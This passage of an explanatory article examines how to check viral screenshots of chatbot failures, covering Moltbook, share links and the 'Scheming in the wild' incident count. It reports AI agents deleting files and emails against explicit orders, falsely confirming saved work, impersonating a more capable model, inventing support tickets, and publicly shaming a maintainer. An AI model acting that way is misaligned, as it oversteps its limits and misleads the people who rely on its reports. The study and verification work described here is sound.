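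Many journalists quoted Grok as apologising. User Mag's *is anyone going to take accountability* lists local NBC and CBS affiliates, The Hill, Newsweek and The Guardian among the outlets that did so. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) adds Reuters, CNBC and the Daily Beast to those whose headlines credited Grok with an apology or with fixing its safeguards. A story carried by ArcaMax said that xAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment, then continued, "Its chatbot posted an apology." Readers could easily have taken the apology as the company's answer.

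When X's safety team finally issued a statement, it did not apologise for Grok's behaviour and blamed the users who had requested the images, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). A reader who had seen only the headlines, which were based on prompted text, would have believed that the people responsible were sorry and were fixing the fault.

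The original failure was still real. Futurism's *Buck Stopper* dismissed the promises of a fix as almost certainly worthless but treated the images as a serious fault. The same account posted the apology and the images in the same week, and only the apology was misleading about what had happened.

### Prompts that become trends

At the end of September 2026, TikTok users began telling ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posting its replies. The chatbot often produced a long personal farewell based on what it had stored about the user. One widely shared reply mentioned a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep logs, trouble at work and abandoned recipes, and ended, "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." A repost on X got more than 14 million views, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026).

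The influencer Alexandra Cross brought the trend to a much larger audience with a video captioned "How could I ever delete this app????" Some viewers took it as a lonely person's sincere farewell. IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026) quotes one who thought she was "telling us how isolated she is". Cross later explained that it was a joke. The output was real and the prompt was widely known, but she was only pretending to leave.

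When a prompt becomes a trend, many more people send it and post screenshots of the replies. Thousands of screenshots of chatbot farewells may show only that thousands of people tried the prompt, and anyone who got a plain "Goodbye, take care" had nothing worth posting.

The replies are still relevant despite the joke, because ChatGPT had no reliable way to tell whether a user was serious. Someone who wanted to stop using it might well have got a similar answer. The News International also notes that nobody had asked for the declaration of love. Commenters complained that the app was competing with a newborn for a mother's attention. Such a reply works against the user only if it makes leaving harder, and a screenshot doesn't show whether it does.

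In other trends, users ask for the behaviour that later looks alarming. In December 2026, users asked ChatGPT to roast them, or make fun of them, based on their earlier conversations. Kumar (2026) reported on this in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*, whose headline continued "AI Is Not As Soft As We Think". The insults look like a hostile outburst only if the screenshot leaves out the user's request.

### The people behind Moltbook

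Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post and humans may only watch. It opened in late January 2026, mostly to agents running on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a schedule. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and called for the end of humanity. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity". One science website reported that the network was threatening a "total purge" of humanity, according to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026).

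Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced three of the most viral screenshots, which showed agents discussing ways to communicate in private. Two led back to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps. Those people had a commercial reason to stage the posts, but this doesn't prove that they wrote or requested them. The third screenshot was fabricated, since the post it showed did not exist on Moltbook. Three screenshots are far too few to estimate what share of viral examples are fabricated or staged, especially since Stewart picked them for their popularity.

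Humans could influence what appeared on Moltbook in several ways. An owner could tell an agent what to post, or give it a personality that made certain posts likely. Until the site's operators fixed a security hole, an outsider could also post directly under any agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that around 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account.

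A particular viral post may be invented even if similar behaviour is real. Kahn explains that language models learn from a lot of science fiction and from forums where people often suggest moving to private messages. An agent on a forum for AIs is therefore quite likely to write about private channels, even if nobody tells it to and it has no plan to escape anyone's control. The writer Scott Alexander let his own copy of Claude take part, and its comments were much like the others on the site.

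This is a good reason not to treat Stewart's findings as proof that agents never write such things. But a forged post still isn't evidence that they do. It may also be more extreme than anything agents write unprompted, in which case the genuine examples would support a milder conclusion.

### What irregular timing can prove

Li tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook humans had directed, using the timing of 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat" that wakes them at set intervals, at least four hours on Moltbook, to check the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post immediately would disrupt that pattern.

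Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could be scored, which excluded 82% of all agents. Of those scored, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

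Li then looked for the first post about each of six viral phenomena and classified the agent behind it. A second test used a shutdown of the site that began on 31 January, after which owners had to log their agents in again. If a topic became much rarer after the restart, Li took this as a sign that it had depended on human effort. (Li describes the shutdown as lasting about 44 hours, although the start and end times given are nearly 68 hours apart.)

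| Phenomenon | Timing of the first agent to post | Share of content before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human-driven |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human-driven |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human-driven |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human-driven |
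| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

In the summary, Li traces four of the six viral stories to accounts with irregular timing, but the detailed results show only three. The manifestos began with an agent in the mixed group, but Li counts them as human-driven because they declined the most after the restart. The phrase "my human" was in Moltbook's instructions to every agent, which invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven and stresses that none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent.

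That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six first posters had a classification, and autonomous agents were a small minority of the site. If those four had been picked at random from all classified agents, Li would still have found no autonomous agents among them about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

An agent can also post at irregular times without a human's involvement. Suppose it wakes every four hours and each time has a probability *p* of posting, independent of what it did before. In the long run, its score approaches √(1 − *p*). If it posts on half of its wake-ups, it scores about 0.71 and falls in the mixed group. It would need to post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. Random skipping alone can't push the long-run score above 1, but interruptions can. An agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.5, unless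 the analyst removes the long gap first. An unreliable home computer could have a similar effect.

Li had no posts whose true origin was known, so the method's accuracy remains unmeasured. The main support for the method comes from the restart, when 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that attentive owners logged their agents in first. But an owner who promptly restores an agent's access may still leave it to write its own posts. Li also attributes a later rise in the share of autonomous agents to their needing no manual reconfiguration and coming back before the humans did, which contradicts the first explanation.

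The other evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Signs of human direction in the text, such as promotional language, were not significantly associated with irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that the two capture different kinds of human involvement, but it also means that neither confirms the other. Li also thinks the first post about consciousness was too sophisticated for an agent to have written by itself, but the post discussed error correction in computing and neuroscience, which language models can easily do. The fall after the restart is hard to interpret because talk of "my human" declined more than did three of the four topics that Li considers human-driven. People and agents may have moved on to newer subjects.

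Li's study shows that Moltbook's posts can't be taken as the spontaneous behaviour of AI agents. The security hole and the owners' control over their agents would justify that caution even without the timing data. The study doesn't establish how many of the viral posts a human wrote or requested. Timing data also can't distinguish between very different kinds of human influence, such as typing a manifesto word for word and telling an agent to post about whatever interests it.

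### Friendly posts and popular attacks

Even genuine screenshots of Moltbook's manifestos would have given a poor picture of the site. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts from its first nine days for keywords signalling friendliness or hostility to humans. It found 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. Fewer than one post in 200 was anti-human, and many of those were satirical.

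The ratio doesn't measure how agents would talk about humans if left alone, because the site's instructions encouraged stories about helping their humans, which probably increased the number of friendly posts. Keyword searches are also unreliable when posts are ironic. About nine in ten posts fell into neither group.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial posts had an average score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 average for normal posts, and received roughly twice as many comments. Most of the adversarial posts were attempts to manipulate other agents or their software, but the group also included anti-human rhetoric. The scores came from votes on Moltbook itself, so they can't explain why the manifestos went viral among humans on other sites.

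The scores of the site's top posts are doubtful evidence of what the agents preferred. The four highest-scoring posts had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, although Zhang and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents. One agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system to cast many votes at once. Three of the four posts came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li identifies these as part of a group of four accounts that produced about a third of the comments in the initial data, often within seconds of each other, and believes that a human was running the group with a script.

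Those four posts together had about 2.8 million points. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined. Adversarial posts averaged 309.3 points, so even if every attack had been a post, their total would be at most about 4.9 million. The four posts therefore supplied more than half of the points behind the sixfold advantage, and their scores were probably inflated.

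Zhang and colleagues also found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although software can run at any hour. They take this as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively. But some owners may simply have switched their computers off at night, and their agents could still have written their own posts during the day.

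## How can a viral example be checked?

Someone checking a viral example needs to know whether an AI produced the output and how readily it would do so again. Evidence on one point can be nearly useless on the other. Repeating the prompt, for example, works well for measuring how often a chatbot gives a certain answer, but it is a poor way to show that a screenshot is forged. Looking for the first post is the easiest check, so it makes sense to start there.

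### The first post

People have usually copied a screenshot many times by the time it goes viral, and each copy can lose the caption, the earlier messages or the author's name. In April 2025, Greg Jenner posted Google's explanation of the saying "You can't lick a badger twice" on Bluesky. He made clear in the post that the saying was invented and that he got the idea from someone on Threads. Anyone who saw only the image might have wondered whether the saying was real.

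Finding the first post also identifies someone to question and sometimes a motive, as with the people marketing messaging apps on Moltbook, but it doesn't show that the output is genuine. MakeUseOf estimates that altering a chatbot screenshot takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and suggests looking for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons. These checks catch only careless forgeries, because a forger can leave no such traces by editing the page's text in a browser before taking the screenshot.

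### What a share link adds

The next step is to ask the person who posted the screenshot for a share link. The link opens the conversation on the provider's own site, where the poster can't simply type over the chatbot's words, so it is much stronger evidence than a screenshot that the chatbot produced them. It often shows the earlier messages too. A transcript pasted into a post may be just as detailed, but it is as easy to alter as a screenshot. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises people to confirm that a link leads to ChatGPT's real domain, since a lookalike site could display anything.

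A genuine share page can still leave out what caused a reply. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their chats, and the chatbot can draw on a memory of past conversations. Suppose a user instructs ChatGPT to insult anyone who mentions homework, then opens a new chat and mentions homework. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a share link don't see the instructions, so the insult would look unprovoked. The link also omits the list of memories and other personal sources behind a reply, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The account holder can see that list, but it may be incomplete.

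The other companies' help pages leave more questions unanswered. Google lets Gemini users share either a whole chat or a single prompt and response. If the chat used a Gem, a customised version of Gemini, the shared page shows the Gem's name, but the user decides whether to include its instructions. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* says that a shared Claude chat includes all messages sent before sharing, but not attached files or raw data Claude retrieved through outside tools. xAI's consumer FAQ (2025) describes public links for Grok but doesn't say what they omit.

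| Chatbot | Can the page omit earlier messages? | Does it show custom instructions? | Does it show memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | No | No list of the memories used |
| Gemini | Yes | A Gem's instructions, if the user agrees; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Claude | No, but it omits attached files | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These gaps matter because personal settings are common. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Grok users can ask it to be "unhinged", so a crude reply may be what the user requested. A Claude user could also put an instruction in an attached file, which viewers of the shared chat could not read.

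Someone checking a viral example can ask the person who posted it for a screen recording that shows the settings, the memory list and the whole conversation. A recording can be faked, but less easily than a still image. ChatGPT's data export also includes custom instructions, but anyone can edit an exported file.

A missing share link is only weak evidence of forgery. The user may not want to share a conversation that contains private details, or may have used a work account that doesn't allow public links. Links also disappear. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default, and a ChatGPT link stops working if the user deletes the conversation. Anyone checking an example should save a copy of the shared page while the link still works.

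### The model and the date

The models behind product names like "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" change. Newer models fail much less often on the same requests, so a genuine screenshot from 2023 may be poor evidence about a chatbot in 2026, even if the post is new.

The checker needs to know the date of the conversation, the exact model, and whether the chatbot was searching the web. These details determine which system to test. They rarely prove that an example is genuine, but they can expose a forgery, for instance if the screenshot shows a model that the company had not yet released.

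### What 300 failed attempts can show

A proper test repeats the exact prompt many times, each time in a new chat, using a fresh account. Small changes in wording can matter. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how language models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, found that most models spotted invented sayings almost perfectly when asked "Is this real?" but did much worse when asked "Is this fake?"

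A ChatGPT user without a fresh account can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized". OpenAI says it may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, so a fresh account is more reliable for testing prompts about topics such as suicide.

If the failure recurs, the original example becomes much more credible, and the share of attempts that fail estimates the failure rate for that prompt. If it never recurs, the rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate. If each attempt fails independently with the same probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a failure, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that prompt is below about 1%.

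That still leaves room for a great many failures at the scale of a popular chatbot. The chance that 300 attempts would reveal a real fault depends on how common it is:

| True failure rate for the prompt | Chance of at least one failure in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% |

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would require three million attempts without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one attempt a minute.

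Repeating a prompt can refute the claim that a chatbot usually fails in a certain way, but not the claim that it did so once. If a chatbot failed at least half the time, the chance of ten successes in a row would be less than one in a thousand. A single failure is harder to rule out because it may be rare. Suppose a checker initially thinks a screenshot is equally likely to be real or forged. If a real failure of this kind would occur in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts without one raise the probability of forgery from 50% to about 95%. If it would occur once in a million attempts, they raise it only to about 50.01%.

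The calculation also assumes that the attempts recreate the original conditions, which is difficult when the failure came at the end of a long conversation. The checker can send the same messages in the same order, but the chatbot will word its earlier replies differently, so by the last message it will be responding to a different conversation. Sending only the last message is an even poorer test.

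### Answers that companies remove

Companies often fix an answer because it has gone viral, so the examples people most often try to repeat are also the most likely to have changed. This happened with Google's AI Overviews in May 2024. heise online's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti* cited a report by The Verge that Google was apparently deleting the viral results by hand. Google said it had used established processes to remove responses that broke its policies and had made more than a dozen technical improvements to its systems.

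For *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*, a Tom's Hardware reporter took his own screenshots of bad answers between 15 and 25 May, some by repeating searches that other people had posted on X. He warned that readers might not get the same results, because Google was still manually blocking the most controversial queries and the answers had a lot of randomness. A Lifehacker Australia writer then tried about two dozen searches, including how to make banana pudding, and got no AI Overviews. AI Overviews had previously answered such questions without error, so Google seems to have cut back on harmless answers as well.

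A checker should look for people who repeated the prompt before the publicity, or within hours of it, to avoid mistaking a repaired fault for a forgery. The checker can also test a new prompt that should trigger the same weakness, since a company that has blocked one answer may not have fixed the cause.

### The company and other users

The provider may have records that show whether the example is genuine. An admission is strong evidence because it is usually embarrassing. A denial, as with the message about a banned Claude user, is weaker evidence, but it is stronger if the company explains how it checked. Useful questions include whether the company found the conversation in its logs and whether the account had custom instructions.

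Reports from other users also help, but only if they are independent. Reposts of the same screenshot add no new evidence. If ten people get the same failure on their own accounts, with prompts they wrote themselves, that is much better evidence that it is real and doesn't depend on one person's settings. Their reports still don't show how often the failure happens, because that also requires knowing how many attempts were made in total.

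### Invented idioms

Jenner's badger example was easy to check because anyone could type a made-up phrase into Google, followed by the word "meaning". Google's AI Overview gave the meaning of Jenner's phrase as "you can't trick someone twice". Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, noted that the trick was at least a few days older than Jenner's post. The software developer Simon Willison thought that the Threads user @writtenbymeaghan had spotted it first.

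Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", which he had just made up, and got a detailed explanation with two irrelevant links. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives five more examples, including "You can't marry pizza". These tests were better than repeating the badger search, because a new phrase couldn't have been on a list of blocked queries and no news article about it existed for Google to draw on. The testers also didn't need a share link from Jenner or a list of his settings, since they got the same kind of answer on their own.

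If Engadget tried only those five phrases, the trick's true success rate on similar phrases was at least 55%, with 95% confidence (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But Engadget didn't say how many it tried, and journalists have little reason to print the phrases that didn't work. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reported that not every random phrase worked. Orland also found that Google said a phrase about a tortoise had no widely recognised meaning. The evidence shows that the fault was easy to trigger in April 2025, but not exactly how often it occurred.

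Straight Arrow News also searched for "milk the thunder". Google cited an article that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned the invented phrase. The same search later produced entirely different sources. A checker looking only for an identical answer would have missed that the fault was still there. A Google spokesperson accepted that nonsensical prompts were still likely to produce odd AI Overviews.

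The checker can also be wrong about what counts as an error. Orland assumed Google had invented badger baiting until he looked it up and found it was a real historical sport. He also listed a Greek myth about Zeus and a golden shower among Google's inventions, and corrected the article after readers pointed out that the myth exists. He considered many of the explanations reasonable attempts to interpret nonsense, and objected more to the confident tone and the false sources. Those faults could mislead someone who had heard an odd phrase and wanted to know whether it was a real saying, but the people who posted the examples already knew their phrases weren't.

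### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults when it told him that he was "a waste of time and resources" and ended its message with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that his sister, Sumedha, was beside him. She then posted about it on Reddit, according to Information Age, so the first post came from a witness.

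PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the post included a direct link to the conversation as well as screenshots. The screenshots alone would have been easy to dismiss as forgeries because the message was so shocking. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’* found that the link still worked on Google's own site, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* recorded the address. Readers could see what came before the message. Vice describes only homework requests, ending with a true-or-false question about households headed by grandparents.

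Google told CBS News that the response had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Together with the link, this statement is very good evidence that Gemini produced the message, though it doesn't fully exclude hidden context. Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated the chatbot. Reddy denied this, and Google didn't answer specific questions about whether it was possible.

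Repeating only the last question would have been a poor test because it left out the rest of the conversation. Also, after Google's changes, a normal answer would have been likely whether or not the original was real.

A second report probably isn't independent confirmation. PPC Land describes screenshots that Kol Tregaskes posted on X on 15 November, in which a user replies "But I don't want to" and Gemini produces more messages urging them to die. The exchange includes sentences from the message to Reddy word for word. Google lets anyone who opens a shared Gemini chat continue it on their own account, so the user had most likely continued Reddy's conversation. A chatbot is much more likely to write a hostile message when the conversation already contains one of its own, so the screenshots are weak evidence of how often Gemini is hostile to a student who only wants help with homework.

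## What can a count of posted failures tell us?

Checking a single screenshot can take days, and a successful check shows only that one failure happened. Some researchers have instead collected posted failures in bulk. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots and share links of AI systems deceiving or defying people. They found 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

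A fivefold rise in posted incidents could mean that AI systems became more likely to misbehave, that more people used them, or that more people posted about it. The count alone can't separate these explanations, but it is useful in other ways.

### What the researchers counted

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the system's user, developer or deployer wants. The pursuit is covert if the system hides its actions, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only one of these conditions. An agent would qualify, for example, if it openly deleted a folder after its user had told it not to.

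This category only partly overlaps with failures against the user. The researchers told their software to leave out ordinary mistakes and made-up facts unless the falsehood seemed to serve some goal of the system's. If a chatbot confidently gives a tenant the wrong notice period and she acts on it, it has failed her, but her case would not be among the 698. The count does include cases in which an agent harmed a stranger while working for someone else.

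### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts on X that mentioned AI, had an image or a chatbot share link, and contained a term suggesting scheming or a strong reaction. The list had more than 1,000 terms, including "sabotage", "without permission" and "yikes". The count therefore excluded failures that people described only in text or only on other sites.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
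|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after a quick screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A fast language model screened the posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. A post without a transcript was supposed to get 0, however alarming its claims. A 3 meant the behaviour could easily be an ordinary error. A 5, the lowest score that counted, meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked more like misalignment or concealment than a mundane fault. The evidence at that level still had some weakness, such as a partial transcript or doubts about credibility. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 required unambiguous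 evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour.

The researchers then merged posts about the same event. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one event, in which an agent running on OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. Without that event, 783 posts remain for 697 incidents, so at least 611 incidents appear in only one post. Besides viral examples, the study therefore covers many failures that one person posted and few others took up.

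Merging posts takes judgement, and some of the results are doubtful. The software grouped five posts about the coding tool Replit, and the researchers split them into five incidents. By the researchers' own description, though, two of the posts concern the deletion of a company's database, two concern a wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of mistakes by several agents. That looks more like two incidents than five. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they show that a late report can be counted as a new incident in a month when nothing new happened.

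### How reliable the scores are

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a version of the kappa score that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, so on these posts the model agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the model because the researchers chose it as the best of the nine on those same posts.

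The test is less informative about how many of the 895 posts deserved their scores. The researchers chose the 52 test posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, whereas credible cases were very rare in the full collection. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every thousand screened posts, about 183 of the 895, or a fifth, would be false alarms, and a test of 52 posts would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

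Forgeries are even harder to detect. Claude had instructions to give low scores to jokes, memes, scams and advertising, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This should remove clumsy fakes, but a forged post that resembles an ordinary complaint about a coding agent might well get through. The experts saw the same posts and images as the models, so a convincing forgery could have fooled both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that nobody can fake a share link, but even a genuine one can leave out the custom instructions that shaped a reply.

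The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and accept that others may not be genuine. They compare their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Some of those reports are wrong too, but regulators still learn from them.

### How serious the incidents were

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The score is mainly a rating of the evidence, although the highest scores also required more serious behaviour. Claude rated harm on a separate scale from 0 to 6. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that most of the harm was limited, minor or easy to reverse, often because programmers had backups.

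The incident that scored 8 happened in February 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python code library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that shamed him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post.

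The evidence that the attack appeared is very strong, because it was public and its target confirmed it. The evidence that the agent acted on its own initiative is weaker, because it depends partly on the owner having released the real instructions, and an owner who had asked for the attack would have good reason to hide it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the case further and concluded that malicious prompting was probably not the explanation. Either way, the person harmed was a stranger to the agent, so this was not a typical case of an agent failing its user.

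In some of the other incidents, agents deleted files or published code after the user had told them not to. In others, they reported work they had never done. One claimed to have saved files and confirmed it twice when asked, and the user lost the data. Another pretended for seven hours to be a more capable model that it had failed to start. Over several months, Grok told a user about nonexistent review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that were supposedly handling the user's suggestions.

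A few people and companies lost a great deal. One coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of student work. Another, asked to clear a cache, wiped a drive containing years of photographs and client files. The collection also includes a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot reinforced the paranoid beliefs of a man involved in a murder-suicide, a claim that has not yet been proven in court.

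Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the worst harms were also the hardest to attribute to scheming. The agent that wiped the drive may have misunderstood the request rather than pursued a hidden aim. The harm to the owner of the photographs is the same either way, but the difference matters for predicting what more capable agents will do.

### A fivefold rise and its possible causes

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise that chance does not plausibly explain. To check whether people were just complaining more, they compared this rise with changes in two other counts. Posts that passed the quick screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI would therefore explain only a small part of the rise in incidents.

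A constant rate of scoring errors wouldn't explain the rise either. If one in every thousand screened posts had been wrongly counted as an incident, about 31 of the first month's incidents and 53 of the last month's would be false alarms. Genuine incidents would then have risen from about 34 to 266, growing even faster than the total did.

But neither comparison count measures how much people used AI agents. Excluding fabrications, the number of posts is interactions × failure rate × posting rate. The table shows what a 4.9-fold rise in posts would imply about the failure rate, using invented figures for the growth in interactions and in the posting rate.

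| Interactions | Posting rate | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up 2.9-fold | Up 1.7-fold | Unchanged |
| Up 1.5-fold | Up 1.3-fold | Up 2.5-fold |
| Up 4-fold | Up 1.7-fold | Down 28% |

The study's data fit all three rows equally well. In the first row, the number of posts rises about 4.9-fold (2.9 × 1.7), although the systems are exactly as reliable as before. In the second, use and posting together account for only a 1.95-fold increase, so the failure rate must have risen 2.5-fold. In the third, the systems have improved, but there are still nearly five times as many posts.

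Interactions with agents very probably grew. OpenClaw, the program behind the deleted emails and the attack on Shambaugh, came out in November 2025, so few people can have used it in the first month. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released new models for agents during the five months. The posting rate may have grown too. The story of Yue's emails spread during the last month, and other users who saw it may have decided that their agents' misbehaviour was worth posting.

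A post also needed good evidence to score 5. If users learned to attach fuller transcripts, the count would rise even if the numbers of failures and posts stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention this possibility.

Even a known failure rate could be hard to interpret, because interactions have become longer. An agent that works for three hours has far more opportunities to overstep than a chatbot that answers one question, so failures per task could rise even if failures per hour of work fell.

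The number of such failures probably rose, since many more people were giving agents access to their files and accounts. But the evidence does not show that an agent was more likely to misbehave on a given task in March than in October. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise in posted failures may reflect a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents or both, and that changes in reporting could also explain it. They concede that they have no denominators and cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme.

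The study also suggests that such counts can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less prevalent. That requires people to post about incidents at a fairly steady rate, which nobody has measured. Later figures show how much the choice of months can matter. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The count almost doubled in a month, but if the observatory still counts incidents as the study did, July's figure suggests no growth since the study's last month. The observatory warns that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems, as InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports.

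The total is also a poor measure of frequency. At the June 2025 pace, ChatGPT alone would have handled about 395 billion messages during the study's 152 days. Dividing by the 698 incidents gives one per 566 million messages, and including other products' messages would make the rate even lower. That would be a failure rate only if users had noticed and posted every failure and the search had found every post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. They point out that many professionals can't share transcripts from work and that less technical users may not recognise a failure when they see one.

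### Collections built from news

Older collections depend much more on journalists. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search for cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. They attribute this to the news media, which prefer human stories and measurable harm and leave out most technical mishaps.

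The number of new entries depends heavily on what the editors do. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, some of which concern events from years earlier. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton noticed reports about AI-made videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur in a country, at a company or during a period.

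Atherton's roundups also show no fivefold rise. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 in the following three months. These counts don't refute the figures from X, because the editors can process only so many cases and most of their cases are of other kinds. Of the 148 later entries, 64 fall under scams, political influence and sexual imagery, where the AI usually did what its user wanted and somebody else suffered. Only 11 fall under agents and cybersecurity.

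MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models to classify the database's entries, including by severity of harm. A pilot compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents. Better classification would make the database easier to use, but would not add the incidents missing from it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that takes its cases entirely from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The harms range from injury to intellectual property violations. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. Articles that appear more than four days after an event may enter the monitor as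 a separate event.

A single entry in the monitor can cover one case or hundreds. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study of 698 cases as one incident, and its *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does the same for the more than 300 cases from July. Anthropic's mistaken suspension of Belo's accounts, described in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, is also one incident. Counting entries gives all three the same weight.

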